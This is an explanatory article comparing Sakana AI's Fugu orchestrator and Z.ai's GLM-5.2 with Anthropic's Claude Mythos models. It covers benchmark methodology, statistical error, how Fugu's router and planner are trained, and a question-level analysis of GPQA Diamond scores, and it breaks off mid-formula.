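# How Sakana AI's Fugu and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 compare with Claude Mythos, and why benchmarks disagree

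## What was claimed about Fugu, GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos is a family of AI models that the American company Anthropic introduced in 2026 and mostly withheld from the public. In June of that year, Sakana AI in Tokyo released Fugu and Z.ai in Beijing released GLM-5.2, both of which were available to far more people. The press soon reported that both systems matched or beat Mythos on selected benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. On other benchmarks the two systems scored below Mythos, and people argued through July about which results to trust.

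Llion Jones and David Ha founded Sakana AI in 2023, according to NDTV. Jones co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper behind today's language models, and Ha had led research at Stability AI. Sakana's Fugu is an orchestrator, a model trained to choose and direct other models, so models from rival companies, including Anthropic, do most of the work. Sakana sells a fast version, Fugu, and a slower one for hard problems, Fugu-Ultra. Most of the comparisons with Mythos are about Fugu-Ultra.

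GLM-5.2 is a single open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Z.ai, which many reports still call Zhipu AI, released it under the permissive MIT licence with no regional restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*.

### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5

"Mythos" in the press can mean any of three models, one of which has a different name.

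Mythos Preview came first, in April. Anthropic held it back from general release because it judged the model too useful to hackers. NDTV relays the company's claim that Mythos found flaws, some reportedly decades old, in every major operating system and web browser it tested. Around 50 vetted organisations, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, got access for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

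Anthropic followed it in June with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 is the direct successor, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) calls its improvement on security benchmarks modest. Anthropic never released the model broadly. Fable 5 was the public version, which is Mythos with added safeguards. When a request touches on hacking or dangerous biology, the safeguards pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model.

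Because of that fallback, a "Fable 5" score may partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI recorded 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%. The same change lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index by only about 0.2 points, so the effect is almost entirely limited to subjects that trigger the safeguards.

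On other tests, the two June models can score almost the same. R&D World (2026) collected their scores from Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents published with its models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Mythos 5 scored 80.3 and Fable 5 scored 80.0. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and Fable 5 scored 84.3. Terminal-Bench includes some security tasks (one involves attacking a cipher), so the safeguards may account for part of that difference.

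### From April to July 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12–13 | A US export-control order suspends access to both |
| June 13 | Z.ai launches GLM-5.2 |
| June 16 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| June 22 | Sakana launches Fugu and Fugu-Ultra |
| July | Sakana announces Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and, on July 21, Fugu-Cyber |

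AI Stats, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists the dates of the Anthropic releases. NDTV reported that the US government, citing national security, asked Anthropic to revoke access for all foreigners. Three days after launch, the models were unavailable. The general public lost access too, not only foreigners, according to ModemGuides' *Sakana Fugu vs Fable 5* (2026). Access partly returned after Fugu's launch.

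Sakana AI based its sales pitch on this episode. In its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, the company argued that a country or business that depends on one supplier can lose its AI overnight, and it offered Fugu as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Mythos was the obvious model to compare Fugu with, because customers had just lost access to it or had never had it.

Z.ai did not report a win over Mythos in July, although people often say that both it and Sakana did. The claim about Sakana is partly wrong.

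On launch day in June, Sakana claimed that Fugu-Ultra stood "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. ModemGuides credits the company with restraint for claiming only parity. But Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), published alongside the comparison, claims that Fugu surpassed both Anthropic models in scientific reasoning. Retellings also exaggerated the claim. For example, a picture caption in The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) says that Fugu beats Mythos 5, a model Sakana had not named in its comparison.

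Z.ai's launch tables compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Mythos. The Decoder's explanation is that Fable 5 had just disappeared and Mythos had never been widely available. The idea that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos came largely from security tests by outsiders and press reports about those tests.

Sakana made two further claims in July. The first, in Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu*, was that Fugu-Ultra had gained up to 7.9 points over the June version and was now "beating" Fable 5 in complex coding and reasoning. The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable* pointed out that every number came from Sakana. Sakana had also added newer models to the pool of workers for this version, so some of the improvement may come from those models rather than from better orchestration.

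The second claim concerned security. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* presented a version of Fugu for cyber defence and reported scores of 86.9% on CyberGym, which tests finding and proving software flaws, and 72.1% on CTI-REALM, which tests turning threat reports into detection rules. Sakana called these results "comparable" to those of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. On CyberGym, Fugu-Cyber scored higher than both, since the launch chart, as copied by Agentpedia, gives Mythos Preview 83.1% and GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%. It also scored higher than Mythos 5, which reached 83.8% according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*.

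These are weak grounds for a ranking, though. Each company reported its own CyberGym score, according to GMagazine, and ThreatCluster's *Sakana AI Launches Fugu-Cyber with High Benchmark Scores Amid Scrutiny* (2026) says Sakana did not disclose how it ran the test. Sakana also described its CTI-REALM score of 72.1 as a success rate, but GMagazine notes that the benchmark awards a reward between 0 and 1 for the whole course of an attempt. The score therefore does not mean that Fugu-Cyber completed 72.1% of the tasks.

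Z.ai has no known counterpart to either July claim.

Two other sets of Fugu scores are easy to confuse with those in the June comparison that started the argument. In the spring, when Fugu was still in beta testing with older workers, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* beta page listed a score of 54.2 for Fugu-Ultra on SWE-Bench Pro. The launch version scored 73.7, but some June reports still used the old number. By December 2026 Sakana was selling Fugu-Ultra v2.0, and its product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, listed a largely different set of benchmarks.

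### How a benchmark score comes about

A score like 73.7 depends on how the model was tested as well as on the model itself. Whoever runs the test chooses the tasks, harness, effort setting and grader beforehand.

A benchmark's tasks may be exam questions, programming puzzles or faults in real software, and testers do not always use all of them. Sakana used all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects, including those with images. A tester who left out the image questions would be giving a somewhat different exam under the same name.

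The harness, the software that gives a model tools, feedback and limits during a test, can raise its score by several points. In the system-card figures that R&D World collected, Mythos 5 scores 59.0 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.5 with them. On BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, it scores 88.0 alone and 93.3 in a multi-agent setup. Because Fugu is designed to put several models on one problem, it can reasonably be compared with Mythos in a multi-agent setup as well as with a single run.

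Effort settings control how long a model reasons before it answers, and more reasoning usually raises both the score and the cost. Sakana compared Fugu with its own workers at their highest effort settings.

The answers then have to be graded, which is trivial for a multiple-choice exam. For code, a program runs the model's solution against a set of tests. For open answers, another language model often acts as judge, as GPT-4o did when Sakana ran CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about reading scientific charts. Graders also make mistakes. Sakana found that some tests in SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, failed correct solutions because the tests relied on outdated software packages, so it updated the packages before running Fugu. The fix was sensible, but Sakana took the rival models' SciCode scores from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and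 those models may have been tested without it.

Even with all of this fixed, luck remains. A benchmark is a sample of the questions somebody could have asked, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how far the score would typically move. If a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, the standard error is

√(p(1−p)/n)

If a model correctly answers half of the 2,500 questions on Humanity's Last Exam, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,500) = 0.01, or one percentage point. With 100 questions, it would be five points. Roughly two-thirds of repeated samples would fall within one standard error of the true value, and roughly 95% within two.

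The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score, because both scores contain error. If the errors are independent, two scores with a standard error of one point each have a difference with a standard error of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. When both models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference is usually a bit smaller, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. This calculation doesn't account for a change of harness or a copying mistake, which can easily matter more than sampling error.

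A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can hardly separate them. SWE-bench Verified, an older relative of SWE-Bench Pro, is close to saturated. Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Mythos Preview score 95.5, 95.0 and 93.9 on it. Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by 6.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 11.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, where the top scores are further from the maximum.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out, and any benchmark that was on the public web before the model was trained is at risk. Sakana wrote that its models had not seen the test benchmarks during training. It can vouch only for the orchestrator, because it did not train the GPT, Gemini and Claude models that do much of the answering.

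### The June scores, benchmark by benchmark

Sakana's main chart combines Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, two of Anthropic's restricted models, into one set of bars. Each bar shows the higher of the two models' scores, or the only score available, so Fugu is compared with different models on different benchmarks. If anything, this makes the comparison harder for Fugu, which has to beat the better model wherever both have a score. But the bars leave out Mythos 5, the strongest of the three on most of the benchmarks that R&D World lists.

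Sakana wrote in the chart's caption that all scores other than Fugu's came from the models' own providers. But in its appendix, Sakana said that it took scores from leaderboards and outside testers when Anthropic had published none, and that its LiveCodeBench baselines all came from Vals AI. Fugu-Ultra's largest known win is on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

The table lists the comparisons with a Mythos-class result on record. Sakana ran every Fugu-Ultra evaluation. ModemGuides copied four of the Mythos-class scores from the chart, and NDTV reported the GPQA Diamond score.

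| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Mythos-class score in the chart | Who ran the Mythos-class side | Winner and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 73.7 | 80.3 | Anthropic | Mythos class by 6.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.1 | 88.0 | Anthropic | Mythos class by 5.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 53.3 | Probably Artificial Analysis | Mythos class by 3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.2 | 89.8 | Vals AI | Fugu-Ultra by 3.4 |
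| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 | 94.6 | Anthropic | Fugu-Ultra by 0.9 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | 86.6 | – | Probably Anthropic | Fugu-Ultra |
| SciCode | 58.7 | – | Probably Artificial Analysis | Mythos class |

That makes three wins and four losses for Fugu-Ultra. The last two rows rest on *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task*, another DeepLearning.AI article, which ranks the models but doesn't give the Anthropic scores. On SciCode, plain Fugu scored 60.1, just behind Fable 5, and Fugu-Ultra was further back. The same article credits Fugu with a win over Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which the June scores contradict, so these two rows deserve less confidence than the other five. Without them the count is two wins and three losses. "Shoulder-to-shoulder" is a generous description of either tally. Both of the larger losses are on tests of agentic coding, where a model works through a software task over many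 steps, and such work is a large part of what Sakana sells Fugu-Ultra for.

Three of the chart's figures do not survive a check against Anthropic's system cards.

The 80.3 on SWE-Bench Pro and the 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 are scores for Mythos 5, which Sakana's rule excludes. Fable 5 scored 80.0 and 84.3. Mythos Preview scored 77.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and has no listed score on Terminal-Bench 2.1. This was most likely an honest mistake, and Sakana may have read Mythos 5's numbers as Fable 5's. Anthropic's launch table seems to have used a shared row for its two new models on at least some benchmarks, since AI Stats lists the same Humanity's Last Exam score for both and traces each to a "starred row" there. The mistake hurt Fugu-Ultra, whose deficit on Terminal-Bench shrinks from 5.9 points to 2.2 with the correct score.

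On Humanity's Last Exam, the error is in the opposite direction and favors Fugu-Ultra. The chart's 53.3 fits the 53% that Artificial Analysis measured for Fable 5, in a run where the model refused 9% of the questions. But Anthropic had published 56.8 for Mythos Preview without tools, which is also how Sakana tested Fugu. Under its own rule, Sakana should have used the higher number. Fugu-Ultra would then trail by 6.8 points, about double the published gap of 3.3. The standard error of the difference is roughly 1.4 points, so the published gap was already hard to attribute to which questions were sampled, and a gap of 6.8 is nearly five standard errors.

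The corrections don't change which model wins on any benchmark. If Sakana had compared Fugu with Mythos 5 throughout, Fugu would lose on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench by the same margins as in Sakana's chart, and on Humanity's Last Exam by 9.0 points.

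## How Fugu directs other companies' models

Sakana named three of the models, called workers, that the June version of Fugu can call: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Plain Fugu sends each input to one worker, while Fugu-Ultra writes a plan that can involve several.

### Plain Fugu picks one worker at a time

Sakana AI built plain Fugu on an existing language model and hasn't said which one. In April the company described Fugu as a small language model, but according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task*, Sakana hasn't disclosed its architecture or parameter count.

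When a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which represent what it has read so far. Normally the model uses a hidden state to predict the next word. Plain Fugu uses it to pick a worker:

1. The orchestrator reads the input and computes a hidden state.
2. A small add-on, the selection head, turns the hidden state into one score per worker.
3. Fugu sends the input to one worker on the strength of those scores, and that worker writes the answer.

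At launch, Sakana AI wrote that Fugu solves a request directly when that is enough. But the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* describes the plain version as always handing the input to a worker and ignoring any text it generates itself. This version adds little delay because it needs only an early hidden state to score the workers, whereas writing a plan would take one pass through the orchestrator for every word or word fragment.

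A long task has many turns, such as a command followed by its output, and Fugu chooses a model again at each one. In a Terminal-Bench task about merging two versions of a program, Fugu used GPT-5.5 to set up the files and start the merge. When the merge produced a conflict, Fugu switched to Opus 4.8. Opus found that neither version contained the rule the program needed, and worked it out from scratch.

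Sakana left nearly all of the underlying model unchanged. It trained the selection head and made small adjustments to some of the model's weight matrices by training only their singular values. Every matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along certain directions and another rotation, and the singular values are the amounts of stretch. A matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns has over a million entries but only 1,024 singular values.

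### Two stages of training

For the first stage, Sakana collected questions with checkable answers, ran every worker on each question several times, and averaged each worker's rewards. A softmax, which turns any list of scores into shares that add up to 1, then converted the averages into targets:

target share of worker j = exp(r_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(r_k/τ)

Here r_j is the average reward of worker j. The temperature τ sets how strongly the targets favor the best worker.

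Suppose three workers average 1, 0.5 and 0 on a question, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives target shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.1, the best worker's share would be over 99%.

Training adjusts the orchestrator until its own shares come close to the targets. The loss, meaning the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

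Σ_j p_j ln(p_j/π_j)

where p_j is the target share and π_j is the share Fugu currently gives to worker j. The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares match. If Fugu gave each of the three workers in the example a third, it would be about 0.27.

The shares record when two workers are almost equally good at answering a question. If Sakana had trained Fugu only to name the best worker, choosing the second would have counted as a complete mistake, even when it was nearly as good.

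It's hard to tell from single questions how well a worker will handle a long task. Sakana found that some models plan well but are unreliable at using tools or editing files, while others look weaker on reasoning tests but work more steadily inside a harness. The second stage therefore uses whole tasks, which Sakana built from sessions in coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. Fugu picks a worker at every turn and scores 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it doesn't.

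A single reward after dozens of choices doesn't reveal which choices were good. Sakana's answer is an evolutionary search called sep-CMA-ES, which never tries to find out. It works in rounds:

1. Make a set of slightly different orchestrators by adding random changes to the current parameters.
2. Run each of them on whole tasks several times and average its rewards.
3. Take a weighted average of the changes behind the best performers, and move the parameters in that direction.

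The algorithm also adapts the size of the random changes. CMA stands for "covariance matrix adaptation". The full method tracks how every pair of parameters should vary together, which takes about 50 million numbers for 10,000 parameters. The "sep" (separable) form tracks only one scale per parameter.

### Trinity, the model for plain Fugu

The selection head and the evolutionary search come from Trinity, a research system that Sakana's Xu, Sun and colleagues described in *TRINITY* (2025). Its orchestrator, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, directed seven worker models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Training adjusted fewer than 20,000 parameters, including those in the selection head.

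Unlike plain Fugu, Trinity assigned each model it chose a role, which was to plan, carry out a step, or check the work so far. A run ended when a checking model accepted the answer or the turns ran out. Sakana dropped these roles from Fugu to save time. That may have made Fugu somewhat less accurate, since removing the roles from Trinity lowered its average over four benchmarks from 70.4 to 67.0.

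Trinity's best-known result is a score of 86.2% on 175 recent LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5, its strongest worker, scored 83.8%. That lead is about four problems, slightly less than the standard error of either score. Trinity scored only 82.3% when limited to two turns, less than GPT-5 alone, but 86.3% with six. On these problems, most of the benefit came from letting models go over each other's work rather than from picking the right model at the start.

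Xu and colleagues also compared ways of training the orchestrator. With tight limits on answer length, the orchestrator scored 61.5% on LiveCodeBench when trained with sep-CMA-ES. It scored 59.2% with supervised training, in which it imitated the best single choice of worker. It scored only 25.3% with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, because one success or failure at the end of a run gives so little information about any one of 10,000 parameters.

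Supervised training came close, but labeling its training data takes far more calls to the workers as tasks get longer. Finding the best worker for 7,000 single-step questions took 147,000 calls. Xu and colleagues calculated that labeling every combination of worker and role over five turns by the same method would take more than 80 billion. Fugu is therefore trained in two stages, using supervised training where labels take few calls to produce and evolution where they take too many.

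Such a small head can choose well partly because the hidden state already separates kinds of question. A simple classifier given only Trinity's hidden states identified which of four benchmarks each question came from without error. Predicting which worker will get a particular question right is harder, though, and the classifier result doesn't show that Trinity can do it.

### Fugu-Ultra writes a plan

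For each request, Fugu-Ultra's orchestrator writes a workflow of up to five steps. Each step names a worker, gives it a subtask in ordinary language, and lists the earlier answers it may see. The user receives the answer from the last step.

This format comes from a second research system, the Conductor. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, give an example for a programming puzzle about counting certain stretches of a list:

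| Step | Worker | Subtask | Earlier answers it may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 2 | Devise an efficient counting algorithm | None |
| 2 | Model 0 | Write the algorithm in Python | All |

With small changes, the same format can describe very different teams. If neither worker could see the other's answer, they would be making independent attempts, and a third worker with access to both could compare them. The orchestrator can also name itself as a worker. When the Conductor did this, it looked at the result of its first workflow and wrote a second one if needed. This raised its score on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 37.8 to 40.0, a gain of about three problems.

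Nielsen and colleagues identified the workers to the Conductor by number instead of name so that it would try all of them, without being influenced by its training data about famous models.

### How Fugu-Ultra learns to plan

Fugu-Ultra learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries things and training makes the successful ones more likely. A workflow earns one of three rewards:

- 0 if the software can't read it
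- 0.5 if it runs but the final answer is wrong
- 1 if the final answer is right

The half point presumably helps early in training, when a model that rarely gets an answer right can still learn to write plans that run. Good individual steps earn no separate reward.

A reward of 1 means little on an easy question and a lot on a hard one. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), deals with this by having the orchestrator write a whole group of workflows for the same question. It then scores each against the others:

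advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four workflows earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.35, so their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first workflow more likely and the last one less likely. The two with wrong answers have an advantage of zero here, but it would be negative if all the other workflows in the group had succeeded. When every workflow in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the question has no effect on training.

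Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor with surprisingly few resources. They started from a model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on 960 problems for 200 rounds, with 64 workflows per question, using two H100 chips. They did not change the worker models, which are many times larger.

The finished Conductor scored higher than every one of its workers on all seven benchmarks in the main comparison. It averaged 77.3, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5, the best worker overall. Many of the margins are tiny. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, it led GPT-5 by less than one problem, and on BigCodeBench it led Gemini 2.5 Pro by about half a problem. Winning on all seven benchmarks is better evidence than any single win, but it doesn't show a large advantage.

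The gaps were much wider when Nielsen and colleagues limited every worker to short answers and little reasoning. On AIME 2025, the Conductor scored 66.7 and its best worker 46.7. But a team of three workers can write three times as much as one, so some of the gain comes from the extra length. In a fairer test on four other benchmarks, single workers could write five times as much. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved its average from 64.1 to 67.6, still below the Conductor's 72.4.

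The wording of the subtasks also mattered. Nielsen and colleagues retrained the Conductor to choose workers without writing subtasks, so it told each worker only to solve the user's question. Its score dropped from 64.3 to 58.6 on LiveCodeBench but barely changed on MATH500, a set of short mathematics problems. This is probably because a programming problem has more requirements for a worker to overlook than a short question does.

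### Why the workers can't watch each other

The Conductor mostly dealt with questions that a worker could answer in one reply. Fugu-Ultra's workers also use tools to open files, run commands and read the results, often many times within one step. Sakana had to decide how much of this activity to show the other workers.

Within a workflow, a worker sees only its own tool use and whichever earlier answers its access list allows. Sakana introduced this isolation to prevent what it calls "orchestration collapse", in which the first worker settles on an approach and all the others follow it. A second worker that has just read the first one's long reasoning adds little as an independent check.

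A case from SWE-Bench Pro illustrates the benefit. Users of a login system got an error when they added another device for one-time passwords. Opus 4.8 traced the fault through the server's code and into an outside library, where it got stuck. Fugu-Ultra then had GPT-5.5 take a fresh look at the problem. GPT-5.5 found that the bug was on the user's side, where two processes were interfering with each other and causing the server error. Opus used that finding to write the fix.

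In a long conversation, Fugu-Ultra writes one workflow after another. If workers were completely isolated, they would keep opening the same files to learn what earlier workers had already found. So Sakana lets workers see the tool use from previous workflows, but keeps them isolated from each other within the current one. The reasoning is plausible, but Sakana published no test with the isolation switched off, so it's unclear how much isolation contributes to the scores.

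The software also has to track which worker ran each command, so that it can return the output to that worker at the right step of the workflow. A single-model assistant doesn't need this bookkeeping because there is only one possible recipient.

### The package-server run

One Terminal-Bench 2.1 task is to set up a package server, a private version of the site where Python programmers download code. The server must offer a package named vectorops.

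Fugu-Ultra gave the job to GPT-5.5, which built the server and then tested whether it could reach it. The test passed.

Fugu-Ultra next told Opus 4.8 to list every concrete risk in what GPT-5.5 had built. Opus found three. GPT-5.5 had used a basic file server instead of software made for Python packages. It had assembled the package file by hand with a zip tool, which made the file fragile. It had also mishandled the task's stripped-down Linux system, so several commands would fail. While looking into these problems, Opus discovered that a stray server process had answered the earlier test, so passing it didn't show that GPT-5.5's work was correct.

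The findings went back to GPT-5.5, which then completed the task.

Nothing prompted GPT-5.5 to recheck its work after a successful test, so the check by another model was probably decisive. It is less clear that the checker had to come from another company, because a second copy of GPT-5.5 with the same instruction to look for risks might also have found the stray process. Sakana chose this run as an illustration and didn't report how often a checker missed a fault or led a worker to abandon a correct answer.

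### When a team can beat its best member

Two conditions have to hold. The workers must fail on different questions, and somebody must be able to tell which answer is right.

Take two workers that each answer 80% of questions correctly. If they fail on exactly the same questions, choosing between their answers can never give more than 80%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions, exactly one is right on 32%, and neither is right on 4%. The team then scores

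0.64 + 0.32s

where s is how often the team picks the right answer when only one worker has it. With a coin toss (s = 0.5) the team scores 80% and has gained nothing. If it picks correctly three times out of four, it scores 88%. A perfect judge would bring it to 96%.

A weak partner makes this harder. Suppose one worker is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, again with independent errors. Only the strong worker is right on 36% of the questions, and only the weak one on 6%. Tossing a coin whenever only one is right would make the team right 75% of the time, far worse than ignoring the weak worker. To do better than 90%, the team has to choose correctly in more than about 86% of the cases where only one worker is right.

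Real workers' errors overlap more than this, since a hard question tends to be hard for everyone. Nielsen and colleagues tested how much the variety in the pool is worth by making GPT-5 fill every position in the Conductor's workflows:

| | AIME 2025 | BigCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 90.8 | 32.8 | 82.3 |
| Conductor with GPT-5 as its only worker | 93.3 | 33.5 | 82.6 |
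| Conductor with the mixed pool | 93.3 | 37.9 | 87.5 |
| Best single worker | 90.8 (GPT-5) | 37.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 84.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

On AIME, the mixed pool added nothing, and any gain the Conductor made came from planning and checking. On the other two benchmarks, nearly all of the improvement over GPT-5 came from the other models, much of it from using Gemini where Gemini was better. Only the last step, from 84.8 to 87.5 on GPQA Diamond, is a gain over the best model in the pool, and it amounts to about five questions out of 198.

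A much weaker model can help if it makes different mistakes. On several BigCodeBench problems, GPT-5 broke the benchmark's strict formatting rules when it was the final checker. The Conductor succeeded once it gave the final check to a far smaller open-weight model.

The second condition is easier to meet in programming, where a worker can test the code by running it, than in trivia, where the judge has to recall the answer or work it out. Fugu-Ultra tries to match the judge to the question. For a Humanity's Last Exam question about the computer game Heroes of Might and Magic III, it had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 answer separately, then had a second copy of Gemini combine their answers. Both answers contained a mistake, but the second copy used the correct parts of each to produce a correct answer. For a question in advanced geometry, Fugu-Ultra used GPT-5.5 as the judge, which resolved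 the difference between Gemini's and Opus's answers by redoing the calculation.

The game question also shows that a team can sometimes answer questions that none of its members can answer alone. Xu and colleagues treated the share of questions that at least one worker got right as an upper bound for Trinity, which came close to it on three of four benchmarks. A team could in principle exceed that bound by combining partial answers. But on multiple-choice tests the bound is too high. If seven workers guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 87% of the time, and the team would have no way to tell which.

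Bad direction can make a team worse than its best member. Mixture-of-Agents, an earlier method, collects an answer from every worker and has one model merge them. In the test with short answers it scored 38.6 on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 alone scored 57.5. The logs showed that wrong answers from weaker workers had often misled the merging model. (Nielsen and colleagues picked that model at random, which can't have helped.)

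A powerful orchestrator doesn't guarantee success either. GPT-5 was given the Conductor's job without any training for it, and directed a team made up of itself, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The team scored 67.4 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 82.9 for GPT-5 alone. GPT-5 relied on Claude for problems that Claude was bad at, and had no feedback to correct this. On GPQA Diamond, however, the same team scored four points higher than GPT-5 alone.

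Plain Fugu has a similar weakness on SWE-Bench Pro, where it scored about ten points below Opus 4.8 even though Opus was in its pool. The scores may come from different harnesses, but a router that sent every turn to Opus should have scored closer to it.

Fugu can outperform the best model it directs and still trail Mythos, which it could not call. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fugu-Ultra's improvement over Opus 4.8 was less than half the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

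### Changing the pool

Sakana says the models in the pool can be swapped, so Fugu can keep working if a supplier withdraws one. Nielsen and colleagues tested a version of this idea by retraining the Conductor on random subsets of its worker models. It outscored Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% on the short-answer test using only open-weight models, and its score did not drop when it used only closed ones. A team without its strongest models can therefore still outscore a single model of middling strength.

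Adding a worker takes more effort than removing one. Plain Fugu's selection head has one output per worker, so a new model needs a new output and some training. Sakana AI expects to spend about two weeks on training and evaluation whenever an important new model comes out.

Sakana AI has changed the pool of models but kept the general design. *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (Sakana AI, September 2026) describes both products as the same core architecture built for different goals. Fugu Max, the cheaper one, draws on Sakana's largest pool so far, which includes many open-weight models, among them NVIDIA's Nemotron family. Customers can remove models from plain Fugu's pool, but the pools of Fugu-Ultra and Fugu Max are fixed.

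## GPQA Diamond: a lead of less than two questions

Sakana based its boldest claim about Fugu on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Both versions of Fugu scored 95.5%, and Mythos Preview scored 94.6%. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* concluded that Fugu exceeds the capabilities of "the Mythos Preview and Fable 5 model class". The test has 198 questions, so the 0.9-point lead is about 1.8 questions.

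### How the test works

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote questions meant to be too hard for an intelligent outsider with a search engine. Other specialists in the same field then tried each question, as did people from outside the field, who could use the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average. Across the wider collection, the experts got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

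Diamond contains the 198 questions that passed a strict filter. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the experts had to agree with the writer's answer, and no more than one of three outsiders could get the question right. A question could also stay in if one expert missed it through a clear mistake, which is probably why LabIndex, a site that tracks benchmarks, lists expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3% rather than 100%.

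A sample question in Inspect Evals' *GPQA* describes two quantum states that last about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The model has to pick an energy difference large enough to tell them apart. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and the uncertainty is roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime. Here that comes to less than a millionth of an electronvolt. Only one of the four options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that.

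With four options per question, random guessing scores 25%, or about 50 questions. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out.

### How much of the lead could be luck

A score of 95.5% means 189 correct answers out of 198. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview five times and reported an average of 94.55%, which is 187.2 correct answers per run. (Anthropic's summary table prints 94.5. The unrounded average is 94.545%, and rounding it twice produces the 94.6 that most people quote.)

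The standard error of Fugu's score is

√(0.955 × 0.045 / 198) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points, which is about three questions. For Mythos Preview it is about 1.6 points. Anthropic's five runs even out the luck of any single run, but they don't remove the luck in which questions the test contains, because the questions were the same every time.

If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, more than twice Fugu's lead of 0.9 points. Two equally good systems would differ by at least this much on about two tests in three. The test would need about 4,600 questions for a 0.9-point lead to reach two standard errors.

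Plain Fugu and Fugu-Ultra both scored 95.5, which makes it less likely that Sakana's result came from a single lucky run. But both answered the same 198 questions and relied mainly on the same worker, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the questions happened to suit one version, they probably suited the other too.

### Comparing the systems question by question

Both systems answered most of the 198 questions correctly. Only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong can show which is better, and comparing total scores doesn't identify them.

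Let b be the number of questions that only Fugu got right and c the number that only Mythos Preview got right. Fugu's lead is then (b − c)/198, and for a small lead the standard error is roughly

√(b + c) / 198

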